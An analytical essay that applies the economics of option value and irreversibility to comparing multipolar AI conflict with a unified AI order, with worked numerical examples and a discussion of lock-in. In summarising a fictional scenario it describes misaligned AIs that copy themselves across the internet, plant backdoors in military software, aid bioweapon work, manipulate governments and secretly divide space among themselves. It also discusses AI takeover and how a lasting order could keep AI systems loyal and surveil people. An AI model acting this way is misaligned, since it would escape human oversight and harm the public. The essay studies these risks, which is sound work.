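# Option value and irreversibility in comparing AI conflict with a unified AI order

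## The two outcomes and what it means to keep options open

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may one day outperform people at most of what decides who holds power, including research, strategy, cyberattack and running armies. If such systems act on their own, a lot depends on whether they are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what the people affected by them would want. A lot also depends on how many of these systems there are and how they interact. They might stay at odds for years, or they might come under a single authority.

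Some people think conflict between AIs is the lesser evil because the future stays open as long as no AI has won, while a victorious order could close it for good. The obvious reply is that a war can close it too, and sooner. Economists have worked for half a century on the closely related problem of when to take an irreversible step. Their tools fit this dispute fairly well, though hardly anyone has applied them to it. Applying them requires a clear definition of "keeping options open", which is usually left vague.

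### Unity and division

In a unified AI order, one AI system, or several bound by an enforced agreement, makes the highest-level decisions for the world. The usual word for the broader idea, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The definition leaves the form of government open. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability) and even a moral code whose followers enforce it on everybody else. A machine singleton might stay almost invisible, guaranteeing security and leaving the rest of life alone, so a unified order could contain a great deal of variety.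 But a singleton might also wipe out civilization on coming to power, as LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* points out.

Unity could come about through conquest, if one AI disables its rivals before they can defend themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the timing of such a race in their draft "The Polarity Problem". Unity could also come about through a merger, or through a treaty backed by enough power to enforce it.

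*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, ends with the last of these routes. Two misaligned systems, Agent-4 from an American company and Deep-2 from a Chinese one, are allied. A third system, Elara-3, is aligned and serves the United States. After coming close to war, the three negotiate. Deep-2 gets rights to half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, and within a year it runs on most of the world's AI chips. People on Earth prosper, with fusion power and a universal basic income, but they have permanently lost three-quarters of space.

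In multipolar AI conflict, two or more powerful AI systems, none of them dominant, use force, sabotage or coercion against each other. Scholars of international relations reserve "multipolar" for a world with more than two centres of power, but a wiki entry on the EA Forum (2021) notes a looser use for any world with more than one. The looser use suits AI better, since two rivals are enough for a war. The conflict might be open war or an armed peace with spying, deterrence and occasional sabotage. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) separates an "oligopoly" of a few AIs in rough balance from a "fully diluted" world of countless AIs, where evolutionary selection largely determines what happens. The number of AIs matters because a few rivals can reach a bargain much more easily than billions can.

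The same scenario describes conflict in the weeks before the treaty. Agent-4 has leaked copies of itself across the internet, and more than a dozen governments run it. It plants backdoors in military software and helps terrorist groups make viruses. An Iranian drone swarm hits a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. If the talks fail, Agent-4 and Deep-2 try to take over, and world war follows. The scenario's author considers this branch plausible too, and says he wrote the peaceful one largely because it was easier to model. The scenario's fairly happy ending is therefore not evidence that such conflicts tend to end in treaties.

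Conflict might also settle into a permanent division between the AI systems. Someone who prefers conflict because it leaves the choice open can't count that outcome as an open choice.

### What an option consists of

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open instead of closing it now. Suppose a homeowner has an old oak close to her house. The roots may be damaging the foundations, and a surveyor will be able to tell her in a month. If she fells the oak today, she can't replace a tree that took a century to grow, even if the surveyor then finds the foundations sound. If she waits, she can decide once she knows whether the roots are doing damage. That makes waiting worth something to her beyond another month of shade. But a storm may bring the oak down on her roof in the meantime, so waiting could turn out worse than felling it today.

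She holds the option, not the tenant upstairs or the neighbours who love the tree. It lets her fell the oak, prune it or leave it alone. It expires, perhaps when the storm comes or when the council puts a preservation order on the tree. To use it, she needs a surveyor who turns up, money, a saw and the willingness to act on what the surveyor tells her. If any of these is missing, she has no option, however long she waits.

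When comparing AI futures, the options that matter are humanity's. AI systems at war can still attack, defect, bargain or wait, but if they are fighting over which of them gets to strip the Earth for materials, those options are worth nothing to the people living there. Even "humanity" is a loose description of who holds the options. A commenter on the forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* observes that the appeal to option value works best when one's own options are kept open, and that humanity as a whole might use its freedom in ways that the person making the argument would find appalling.

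The option could let people decide which AI to trust with more power and which to shut down, correct a mistake in a system's goals, or set the terms of a unified order before accepting one. It expires when one side wins, the war does too much damage, or people lose the last of their leverage, and nobody knows when that will be. To use the option, people need information that lets them distinguish the good choice from the bad one before it expires. Enough of them must then agree, and they must control physical resources such as chips, electricity or weapons so that the AI systems can't ignore their decision.

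*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* is about whether to prevent human extinction so that later generations can decide if civilization should continue, but its objection also applies to the choice between AI conflict and a unified AI order. The inhabitants of the worst futures would probably lack the power or the motive to change course, since a future whose inhabitants had both would hardly be among the worst. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm in the long-run future to come from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AI. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who says the usual argument relies on successors being wise and careful, which is the case where things have already gone right. Gloor still thinks option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", though not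 overwhelmingly.

Humans may have little say in either outcome. In the AI Futures Project scenario, three AIs work out the division of space among themselves. The White House goes along because it sees no other path, and the other governments sign what they take to be an arms control treaty, unaware of the deal behind it. Humans were losing influence before this unification. In the months of conflict before the treaty, Agent-4 and Deep-2 were steering the governments that relied on their advice and flooding the internet with propaganda. Many futures were still possible then, but people were choosing among very few of them, because an unsettled outcome is an option only for those who can help settle it.

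Three irreversible events therefore belong in the comparison:

- A lasting unified order takes hold, one that people can neither leave nor amend. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.
- War destroys humanity, or so much of what people depend on that no good future remains within reach.
- Humanity loses the ability to act. People may be alive and even comfortable, but no decision of theirs changes what the AI systems do.

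Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before it, and all of these can qualify. The loss of the ability to act is the easiest to overlook, since it can happen under unity or in the middle of a war without anyone noticing at the time. Leaving it out would make conflict look better than it is, as would treating unification as the only irreversible step. A unified order must also be lasting to close the choice. One that people could still dissolve, by a procedure the AI could not block, would not yet have done so.

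### Safety in numbers is a different argument

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a world with several superintelligences is probably safer for humanity than a world with one. In their example, each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. In a unipolar outcome, a single AI defeats all the others, and there is a ten per cent chance that the winner is aligned. In a multipolar outcome with many AIs, the law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that about ten per cent are aligned, and these can advocate for humanity. They think humanity is more likely to survive in the second case. They add that people might keep some influence even if most of the AIs are misaligned, by joining coalitions as small states do in world politics.

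In the thought experiment, the expected share of aligned AIs is ten per cent whether there is one AI or many, but the spread around that average differs. With one AI, the share is either 0 or 100 per cent. With *n* AIs whose alignment is independent, the variance of the share is 0.1 × 0.9 / *n*, which falls from 0.09 for one AI to 0.0009 for a hundred. Whether a smaller spread helps depends on how many aligned AIs humanity needs as advocates. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates, and assume that all the AIs are equally powerful.

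| What humanity needs in order to survive | Chance with one AI | Chance with 100 independent AIs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% of AIs aligned | 10% | about 98% |
| At least 20% of AIs aligned | 10% | about 0.2% |

So a hundred AIs are far safer than one if a small minority of aligned AIs is enough to protect humanity, and far more dangerous if it isn't. If humanity's prospects rise in proportion to the aligned share, the two outcomes are equally good on average. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognize that survival takes a "critical mass" of aligned systems. The case for a hundred AIs depends on how large that mass is, and on whether each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Developers copy one another's methods, so one shared flaw in training could leave all hundred misaligned. If their alignment were perfectly correlated, a hundred AIs would be no safer than one.

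This is an argument from diversification, like the case for buying a hundred stocks instead of one. It would hold even if nobody learned anything more or made another decision after the AIs were built, whereas option value would then be zero. Conversely, a single AI that people could reliably switch off and retrain would offer a lot of option value but no diversification. Bostrom's warning that a singleton puts all the eggs in one basket is also about diversification, although some of what he says next is closer to option value. In a divided world, a failing state can copy a better-run neighbour, and its people can move away.

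The ten per cent case is also limited because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument favours having many AIs but gives no reason to want those AIs at war. They count peaceful cooperation among AIs as multipolar, and they expect the multipolar outcome to become safer as persistent conflict becomes less likely. Their main worry about that outcome is long, fruitless warfare, in which humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" even with many aligned AIs. They allow that a one-time gamble on a single AI might be safer if such conflict is likely enough, and they call their overall judgment tentative.

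One argument in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* does depend on learning. If no single AI takes control, a failure with the first powerful system need not be final, because people can study what went wrong and do better with the second and third. The essay calls this having "multiple shots on goal" and gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Alignment researchers in 2015 almost certainly could not have aligned GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error on earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well.

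This is much nearer to option value, and it likewise requires that people survive the first failure and still be the ones building, or at least correcting, the next system. The essay also reports a serious worry that an AI that devotes part of its effort to helping humans may fall behind rivals that devote all of theirs to growth, so competition could gradually erode alignment. Later attempts would then benefit from better knowledge but face a harsher environment, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

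### Variance and risk aversion

People sometimes defend conflict because it makes the future less predictable. They reason that if a misaligned unified order is sure to be terrible, any gamble is an improvement. This is a preference for variance, which differs from option value. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails. The bet is worth nothing on average to a player who must decide before seeing the coin. If she can look first, it is worth $50 on average, because she bets only when it lands heads. Doubling the stakes raises that value to $100, but the bet is still worth nothing on average if she can't look first.

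A wider spread of outcomes is good for someone who can decline the bad ones. War among AI systems surely widens the spread, but it doesn't by itself let humanity see an outcome before accepting it. Preferring a gamble to a certain disaster is still coherent, but that preference has nothing to do with the value of waiting, and it would justify an immediate lottery as much as a long war.

Option value is also confused with risk aversion, partly because economists once used the term for something that depends on risk aversion. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod pointed out that people may pay to keep a park open even if they never end up visiting it. Later economists analysed this payment as something like an insurance premium, which people pay because they dislike risk. The player who looks at the coin gains $50 on average, so looking is worthwhile even if she doesn't mind risk. Humanity can likewise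 have reason to postpone an irreversible step without being risk-averse, and a very risk-averse person might still refuse to postpone it if waiting means living through a war that could kill everyone.

### The opposing positions

Those who want AI systems to stay divided mostly fear that the harms of unity would be permanent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post arguing for decentralized AI, warns that central control could lock in the wrong values, create a single point of failure and draw ruthless people to the top. The alternative it recommends is cooperation among many humans and AIs, not a standoff between hostile ones. Those who lean towards unity worry more about the harm division could do in the meantime. Bostrom argues that a singleton of a good type could end arms races that might otherwise lead to extinction, and could check evolutionary pressures that favour dreadful ways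 of life. People who doubt option value altogether disagree with both camps, because they don't expect humans to be in charge of anything by the time the choice has to be made. The two dangers also overlap. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that a believable attempt at unification might provoke rival powers to strike first, while Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and risky.

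## Calculating the value of waiting

Economists first worked out how to value this kind of waiting in two articles published in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a planner should build on a stretch of wilderness if nobody yet knows what the wilderness is worth. Claude Henry's article presented a closely related result. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced each unknown future benefit with its average and approved a project if the total was positive. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) concedes that this may seem irrational, but says that generations of analysts, including himself, did it.

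An average is a good guide for a planner who has to decide today. If she can wait until botanists have surveyed the land, she can build if they find nothing and leave the place alone if they find something precious. That does better than committing now to whichever choice looks better on average. If she has already built, the discovery comes too late. Someone who expects better information later should therefore take a less irreversible position today, which Henry called the "irreversibility effect." *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports that laboratory subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's result.

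Fisher and Hanemann (1989) base an example in *Option Value* on a real discovery. Botanists in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico, had found a wild perennial relative of corn that is immune to several major viral diseases. If breeders could turn it into a commercial crop, corn would become cheaper to grow, but this required the plant's habitat to survive. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would pay. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation.

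A planner going by those averages would expect to develop the land eventually. She would start at once if development brought in even slightly more than preservation during the first period. But the chance to find out about the corn before deciding was worth $0.328 billion, so she should start at once only if development's first-period lead over preservation exceeded that amount.

### The two-period model

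The simplest version has two periods. In the first, a decision-maker either takes an irreversible step, which leaves her nothing more to decide, or waits. If she waits, she chooses again in the second period, when she may know more.

The economist Christian Traeger uses this set-up to sort out a confused vocabulary. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares people who differ in what they expect to be able to do later. One thinks she must act now or never. Another knows she can act later but expects no news in the meantime. A third knows she can act later and expects to learn the truth first. Four expected values are enough to describe them:

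- *A* is the value of acting now. It is the same for all three people.
- *N* is the value of never acting.
- *B* is the value of holding off blind, with no news to come. In the second period she makes whichever choice has the higher expected value on today's evidence.
- *L* is the value of holding off and learning. She makes the best choice in each possible case, and *L* is the average of the results.

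Calculating *B* means averaging each choice's value over the possible cases, then picking the choice with the higher average. Calculating *L* reverses the order of these steps, picking the better choice in each case before averaging.

Three differences between these values have names:

- Net present value = *A* − *N*. This is what acting now gains over never acting.
- Simple option value = *B* − *N*. This is the value of still being able to take the step later, even if nothing is learned.
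- Quasi-option value, or *Q* = *L* − *B*. This is the value of what can be learned before the step, given that she postpones it.

Acting now is right only if *A* is greater than *L*. Subtracting *N* from both sides turns this into Traeger's rule:

**Act now only if net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.**

The simple option value is easy to forget. A homeowner who leaves her oak standing this month can still fell it next month and get most of the benefit of felling it today. By waiting, she therefore loses only the value of getting that benefit sooner, not the whole net present value.

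Neither option value can be negative, because someone who can act later doesn't have to, and someone who receives news can ignore it. The second fact is a case of Jensen's inequality, which Fisher and Hanemann use to prove that *Q* is never below zero, without assuming that the decision-maker dislikes risk.

*Q* is also conditional on waiting. Fisher and Hanemann stress that it can be positive even when acting now is the right decision. The information would have had some value if the person had waited, but it has none once she acts, because she can no longer make the choice it would have helped her with.

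These results are simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that some of them need changing when a planner can develop part of the land and leave the rest undeveloped. They may also need changing for a unified AI order that people could accept in stages.

### Traeger's example

An investor can pay 1 for a project that will turn out to be worth 4 or 0, with even odds. Investing now has a net present value of ½ × 4 − 1 = 1. Never investing yields 0, so the usual analysis would approve the project.

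If she waits one period, she multiplies every payoff by a discount factor β, the value today of one unit received next period. A β of 0.9 means she counts next period's gains at nine-tenths of their size.

Suppose first that no news will come. If she waits, she will invest next period on the same odds, which is worth β today, so the simple option value is β. Investing now is worth 1, and β is less than 1, so she would do better to invest at once.

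Now suppose she will learn what the project is worth before paying. If the news is good, she invests and gains 4 − 1 = 3, and if it is bad, she keeps her money. Waiting is then worth ½ × 3β = 1.5β, and the quasi-option value is 1.5β − β = β/2. This is the loss of 1 she avoids, multiplied by the one-half chance of bad news and discounted for the delay.

Waiting is better if β + β/2 is greater than 1, so β must be above 2/3. At β = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, compared with 1 for investing now. At β = 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.75, so she should invest now even though she could learn something useful by waiting. Arrow and Fisher recognized this in their 1974 article, which, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*, never claimed that people should refuse every irreversible step, only that irreversibility reduces the benefits they weigh against the costs.

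If the investor compared net present value with *Q* alone, she would always invest immediately, because in this example net present value is 1 and *Q* is at most one-half. That would be a mistake for any β above 2/3.

### The Dixit-Pindyck value

Economists who study business investment reached a similar idea through finance. A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds a similar right. Economists call this kind of right to take a practical step later a real option, and they value it using methods from finance. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this work to a wide audience in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

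Their option value compares the best the investor can do when she may invest now or later, with news on the way, with the best she can do when she must invest now or never. In the notation above, it is

the larger of *A* and *L*, minus the larger of *A* and *N*.

If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, she should wait. If it is zero and the net present value is positive, she should invest now. Otherwise she may as well drop the project. In Traeger's example, the value is 1.5β − 1 when β is above 2/3 and zero when it is below, which leads to the same decision as the other rule.

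The figures can still look quite different. Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 this year. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100 for good, with even odds, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives these results:

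| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Net present value of building now | $600 |
| Simple option value (building next year whatever happens) | $545 |
| Quasi-option value | $227 |
| Value of waiting to see the price | $773 |
| Dixit-Pindyck value | $173 |

Under both rules the firm should wait, since $773 is more than $600. The quasi-option value of $227 is the whole gain from seeing the price first. The Dixit-Pindyck value of $173 is that gain minus the roughly $55 the firm loses by delaying ($600 − $545).

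Fisher argued that the two values are equivalent, and hoped this would give environmental economists a "license" to use the much larger body of results about investment. Mensink and Requate found flaws in his proof. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, they split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value (+227 for the widget factory) and the effect of pure postponement (−55).

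There is still some disagreement about which value to use. The 2015 finance paper firmly favors Dixit and Pindyck's, because relying on *Q* alone leads to bad decisions in just the cases where the decision is hard. Traeger agrees that their rule is more straightforward, but he thinks *Q* and the simple option value better show what the decision-maker gains by learning and loses by waiting. That makes them more useful for AI conflict, where people disagree mainly about whether humans would learn anything and how much would be lost by waiting.

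### A two-period AI example

In the AI version, the irreversible step is accepting a unified AI order that people can't later dissolve. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the order has a probability *p* = 0.5 of being tolerable, and that a tolerable order is worth 1 and an intolerable one is worth 0. If people never accept unity, the AI systems stay separate for good. The expected value to humanity of this lasting division, including its risks, is *r* = 0.3.

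Suppose also that the AI systems remain in conflict for one period while humanity waits. The conflict does no damage, nobody discounts the future, and by the end of the period people know for certain which kind of order is available. These assumptions favor waiting, and the assumption of no damage could easily fail in a war.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unity now (*A*) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.50 |
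| Never accept it (*N*) | *r* | 0.30 |
| Hold off and learn nothing (*B*) | the larger of 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hold off and learn (*L*) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.65 |

The net present value of unity is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, so unity is the better choice on present evidence. The simple option value is also 0.20, because without discounting or damage unity is worth as much next period as it is today. The quasi-option value is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. The two option values add up to 0.35, so waiting is worth 0.15 more than choosing unity now.

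The Dixit-Pindyck value is also 0.15. According to the 2015 finance paper, the two values are always equal when there is no discounting and postponement forgoes no benefits, and both conditions hold here.

All of the gain comes from the half of cases in which unity would turn out badly. People then choose lasting division and get 0.3 instead of 0. If *r* were 0, learning the same facts would not help them, because a bad order and lasting division would both be worth 0. Waiting to learn would then be worth 0.50, the same as accepting unity at once, and *Q* would be zero.

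Someone who thinks that lasting division among misaligned AIs would also be a disaster can't argue for conflict on the grounds that people might learn something while the AIs are fighting. That argument works only if people who learn that unity would be bad have a reasonably good alternative to choose.

Learning is also worth nothing at the other extreme. If *r* were 1, people could never do better than division, and even the best news about unity would give them no reason to accept it. In general *Q* is the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *r* and *p* × (1 − *r*). With *p* at 0.5 it varies like this:

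| Value of lasting division (*r*) | Net present value of unity | Simple option value | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Learning is worth most when the two outcomes look equally good beforehand, because that is when news is most likely to change the decision. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, makes the same point with a more general model of forests and other natural resources. If the decision-maker would make the same decision whatever she learned, the quasi-option value is zero. For it to be positive, some of the possible news has to be good and some of it bad.

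A less reliable test is worth less, and it can be worth nothing even when it is more accurate than chance. Suppose people can test an AI's goals to learn whether the proposed order would be tolerable, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time. They accept unity if the order passes and choose division if it fails. Waiting is now worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, so the test adds 0.10. With 80 per cent accuracy it adds 0.05. With 70 per cent accuracy it adds nothing and gives people no reason to wait, because an order that fails still has a 30 per cent chance of being tolerable, so accepting it is worth 0.3, the same as division.

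The model also leaves out competition. It assumes that a single decision-maker can wait for a period without anyone else taking the step in the meantime, but AI systems at war could bring about unification while humanity waits. The 2015 finance paper mentions only one study that applied quasi-option value to competitors, by Fuji and Ishikawa in 2012, and reports that they ran into theoretical difficulties. The AI example is therefore best read as assuming that humanity can postpone unification, which may not be true when the time comes.

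Another assumption is that people learn by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which the information comes only from development. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone building on the land, but nobody can be sure how much oil lies off the coast of California without drilling some wells. Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing some development.

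People may be able to learn only part of how a unified AI order would treat them before it exists. Researchers could study the AI systems' goals in advance, but people might not see how an order that no longer fears any rival behaves until they had lost the power to object. A small trial would help if people could end it, and if the AI didn't behave better during the trial than it would afterwards.

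There is little evidence, even in environmental economics, about how large these values are in real decisions. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa suggests that the value of waiting can be large. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up another year of learning was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvements.

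The Costa Rican result seems more likely to hold for AI. In the example, raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the net present value of unity by 0.4 but doesn't change the quasi-option value. People who disagree that much about lasting division won't resolve their disagreement by calculating the value of information more carefully.

### When volatility helps

As with the coin bet, a wider spread of outcomes helps only those who can see the outcome first and decline it. Traders can do this with an option on a share, so they pay more for the option when the share's price swings widely. A turbulent conflict among AIs would make humanity's options more valuable only if humanity could do the same.

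In this example, the average value of unity stays at 0.5 and the value of lasting division at 0.3, while the spread between good and bad orders grows. The numbers are again only illustrations, and a negative value means an order is worse than one worth nothing.

| Unity is worth, with even odds | If people must accept it unseen | If people can look first and decline | Gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|
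| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 or −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In the top row, looking first is useless because even the worse order beats division. In the bottom row, the good order is much better, and people who can refuse the bad one get the full benefit of that improvement. They never get less than 0.3, however terrible the rejected order would have been.

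A payoff of this shape is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards. Graham-Tomasi cites a theorem by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz that if a quantity becomes more spread out while its average stays fixed, the expected value of any convex function of it rises or stays the same. It would stay the same here if the possible values of unity changed from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. Without the right to refuse, the graph of the payoff is a straight line, so every entry in the second column is 0.50.

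The spread in the table represents uncertainty about what a unified order would be like, and that uncertainty would exist in peacetime too. War adds risks that nobody can decline, such as a missile hitting a city.

Graham-Tomasi distinguishes greater risk from better information. In the bottom row, people find out for certain which order they are facing. A chaotic war might well widen the range of possible orders while making the truth about them harder to discover, because propaganda would spread and the most knowledgeable researchers would be cut off from one another. The gain from looking could then fall even though more was at stake.

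### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the same gain twice. The 0.65 for waiting and learning already includes the full gain from learning, so an advocate of waiting who adds the quasi-option value of 0.15 gets 0.80, which is wrong. Adding the Dixit-Pindyck value to *Q* is the same mistake, since in this example both measure the same 0.15. The OECD chapter criticizes analysts for often treating quasi-option value as one more benefit of preserving the environment, alongside benefits such as recreation. It quotes a textbook by A. Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who say there is no reason to calculate *Q* if one already plans each decision in the right order.

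Freeman himself made a related mistake in a 1984 article, where he disputed that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. In Traeger's example with β = 0.5, the quasi-option value is 0.25, yet the investor who waits ends up 0.25 worse off than if she had invested immediately. Someone who says that continuing conflict "has option value" could mean either quantity, so a listener needs to find out which one.

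Another error is to mistake a low opinion of unity for option value. Suppose someone thinks a unified AI order has only a 10 per cent chance of being tolerable, and values lasting division at 0.3. For her, accepting unity now is worth 0.10, and waiting to learn whether it would be tolerable is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Waiting gains her 0.27, but she would gain 0.20 of that by rejecting unity permanently today, because she already thinks division is the better prospect, so only the other 0.07 comes from learning.

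Traeger gives a similar example, in which a project costs 1 and pays 1.5 or 0 with even odds, so it loses 1/4 on average. Postponing it gains (1 + β)/4 over investing now. That gain is the sum of 1/4 from not investing in a bad project and only β/4 from learning. In the AI case, the quasi-option value falls towards zero as *p* does, so the people most convinced that unity would be terrible have the weakest grounds for citing it as a reason to wait. They may be right about unity, but then they should defend their view of *p* and *r* directly. To find out which argument someone is making, we can ask whether she would still wait if she knew she would learn nothing more.

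It is dangerous to assume that waiting is safe. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay often reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes removes the chance to act at all. Delay can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will have improved. The OECD chapter raises the same difficulty about global warming. Governments that postpone action may avoid spending money they can't get back, but the planet keeps warming while they study the problem, and some of the damage is also irreversible.

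Delaying a decision about unified AI in the middle of a war would likewise bring both a possible gain and a risk of loss. With the figures used here, a chance of just over 23 per cent that war destroys everything of value before the news arrives would cancel the gain from waiting.

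## How permanent a unified AI order would be

The calculations so far treat unity as irreversible. If people could leave a bad order, they would have much less to gain by waiting. Take the earlier illustration, in which unity has an even chance of being tolerable (worth 1) or intolerable (worth 0) and lasting division is worth 0.3. Now add a probability *e* that people in an intolerable order can return to division without loss. Accepting unity at once is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × *e* × 0.3, and the gain from waiting to learn shrinks from 0.15 to 0.15 × (1 − *e*), which is zero if escape is certain. With *e* at one-half, a risk of about 12 per cent that war destroys everything cancels the gain from waiting, compared with 23 per cent if escape is impossible.

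Anyone who prefers conflict because it keeps the future open therefore has to believe that *e* is low. The best-known arguments for this come from work on lock-in.

### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a sharp fall in the number of likely long-run outcomes for a particular feature of the world. Before lock-in, there must be notable uncertainty about how that feature will turn out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

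The probabilities are those that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilizations, so an order could be locked in while the people living under it still believed they could change it. By this definition, a permanent division can also be a lock-in event if groups spread so far through space that they can never coordinate again.

Their main concern is global value lock-in. Before lock-in, powerful actors might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Lock-in need not be permanent, but it must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is. A misaligned AI that defeated every rival and kept its goals would be a clear case, even if billions of people objected to those goals, because only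 the values of powerful actors count.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in as key aspects of civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues chose not to use this older definition, which raises the often difficult question of who is unable to make the change. An assessment of option value has to answer that question, however, because the options that matter are humanity's.

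### How an AI order could last

An institution meant to last millions of years first needs an accurate record of its purpose. Written rules preserve only part of what their authors meant. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind and consult it about cases nobody foresaw.

Stored data decays, but computers can correct errors by keeping several copies of each bit and using the majority value. In a forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden estimated what it would take to protect a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years, using an error rate for ordinary computer memory. A bit with no backup has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving. Three copies of each bit, compared daily, would still leave a million or more errors across the petabyte. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, to protect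 against earthquakes or careless deletion, takes 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for everything a civilization produced, but a small one for the minds of a few decision-makers. The estimate assumes that a working civilization keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out machines.

The institution also needs staff who stay loyal to its purpose. Human officials and soldiers have wishes of their own. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) expect a regime to find permanent loyalty much easier to secure from AI supporters. But an AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns might alter its goals. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agree. For routine work, it could reset its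 systems often and have more reliable ones supervise them. If some argument kept turning the systems against the original purpose, the institution could prevent them from hearing it. As a last resort, it could stop all work in philosophy, or even in technology.

Finally, the institution has to survive attacks and disasters. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It can then spread copies of everything it needs around the world, so that no local disaster destroys them all. They cite an estimate that a natural disaster has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ending civilization this century, and AI systems with their own power supply could survive many disasters that would kill people by blocking sunlight. The institution could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human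 brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price of computing has been falling for decades. The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, establishing a comparable power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

They consider the points about storage and defence solid. They are less sure about loyalty because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if aliens don't interfere.

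They argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one, and they allow that perhaps almost no humans would want one whose goals could never be revised. They also assume that its builders know how to align AI with a chosen goal, and they explicitly set aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Applying their argument to a misaligned order therefore extends it to a case they did not examine.

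### From ten years to for ever

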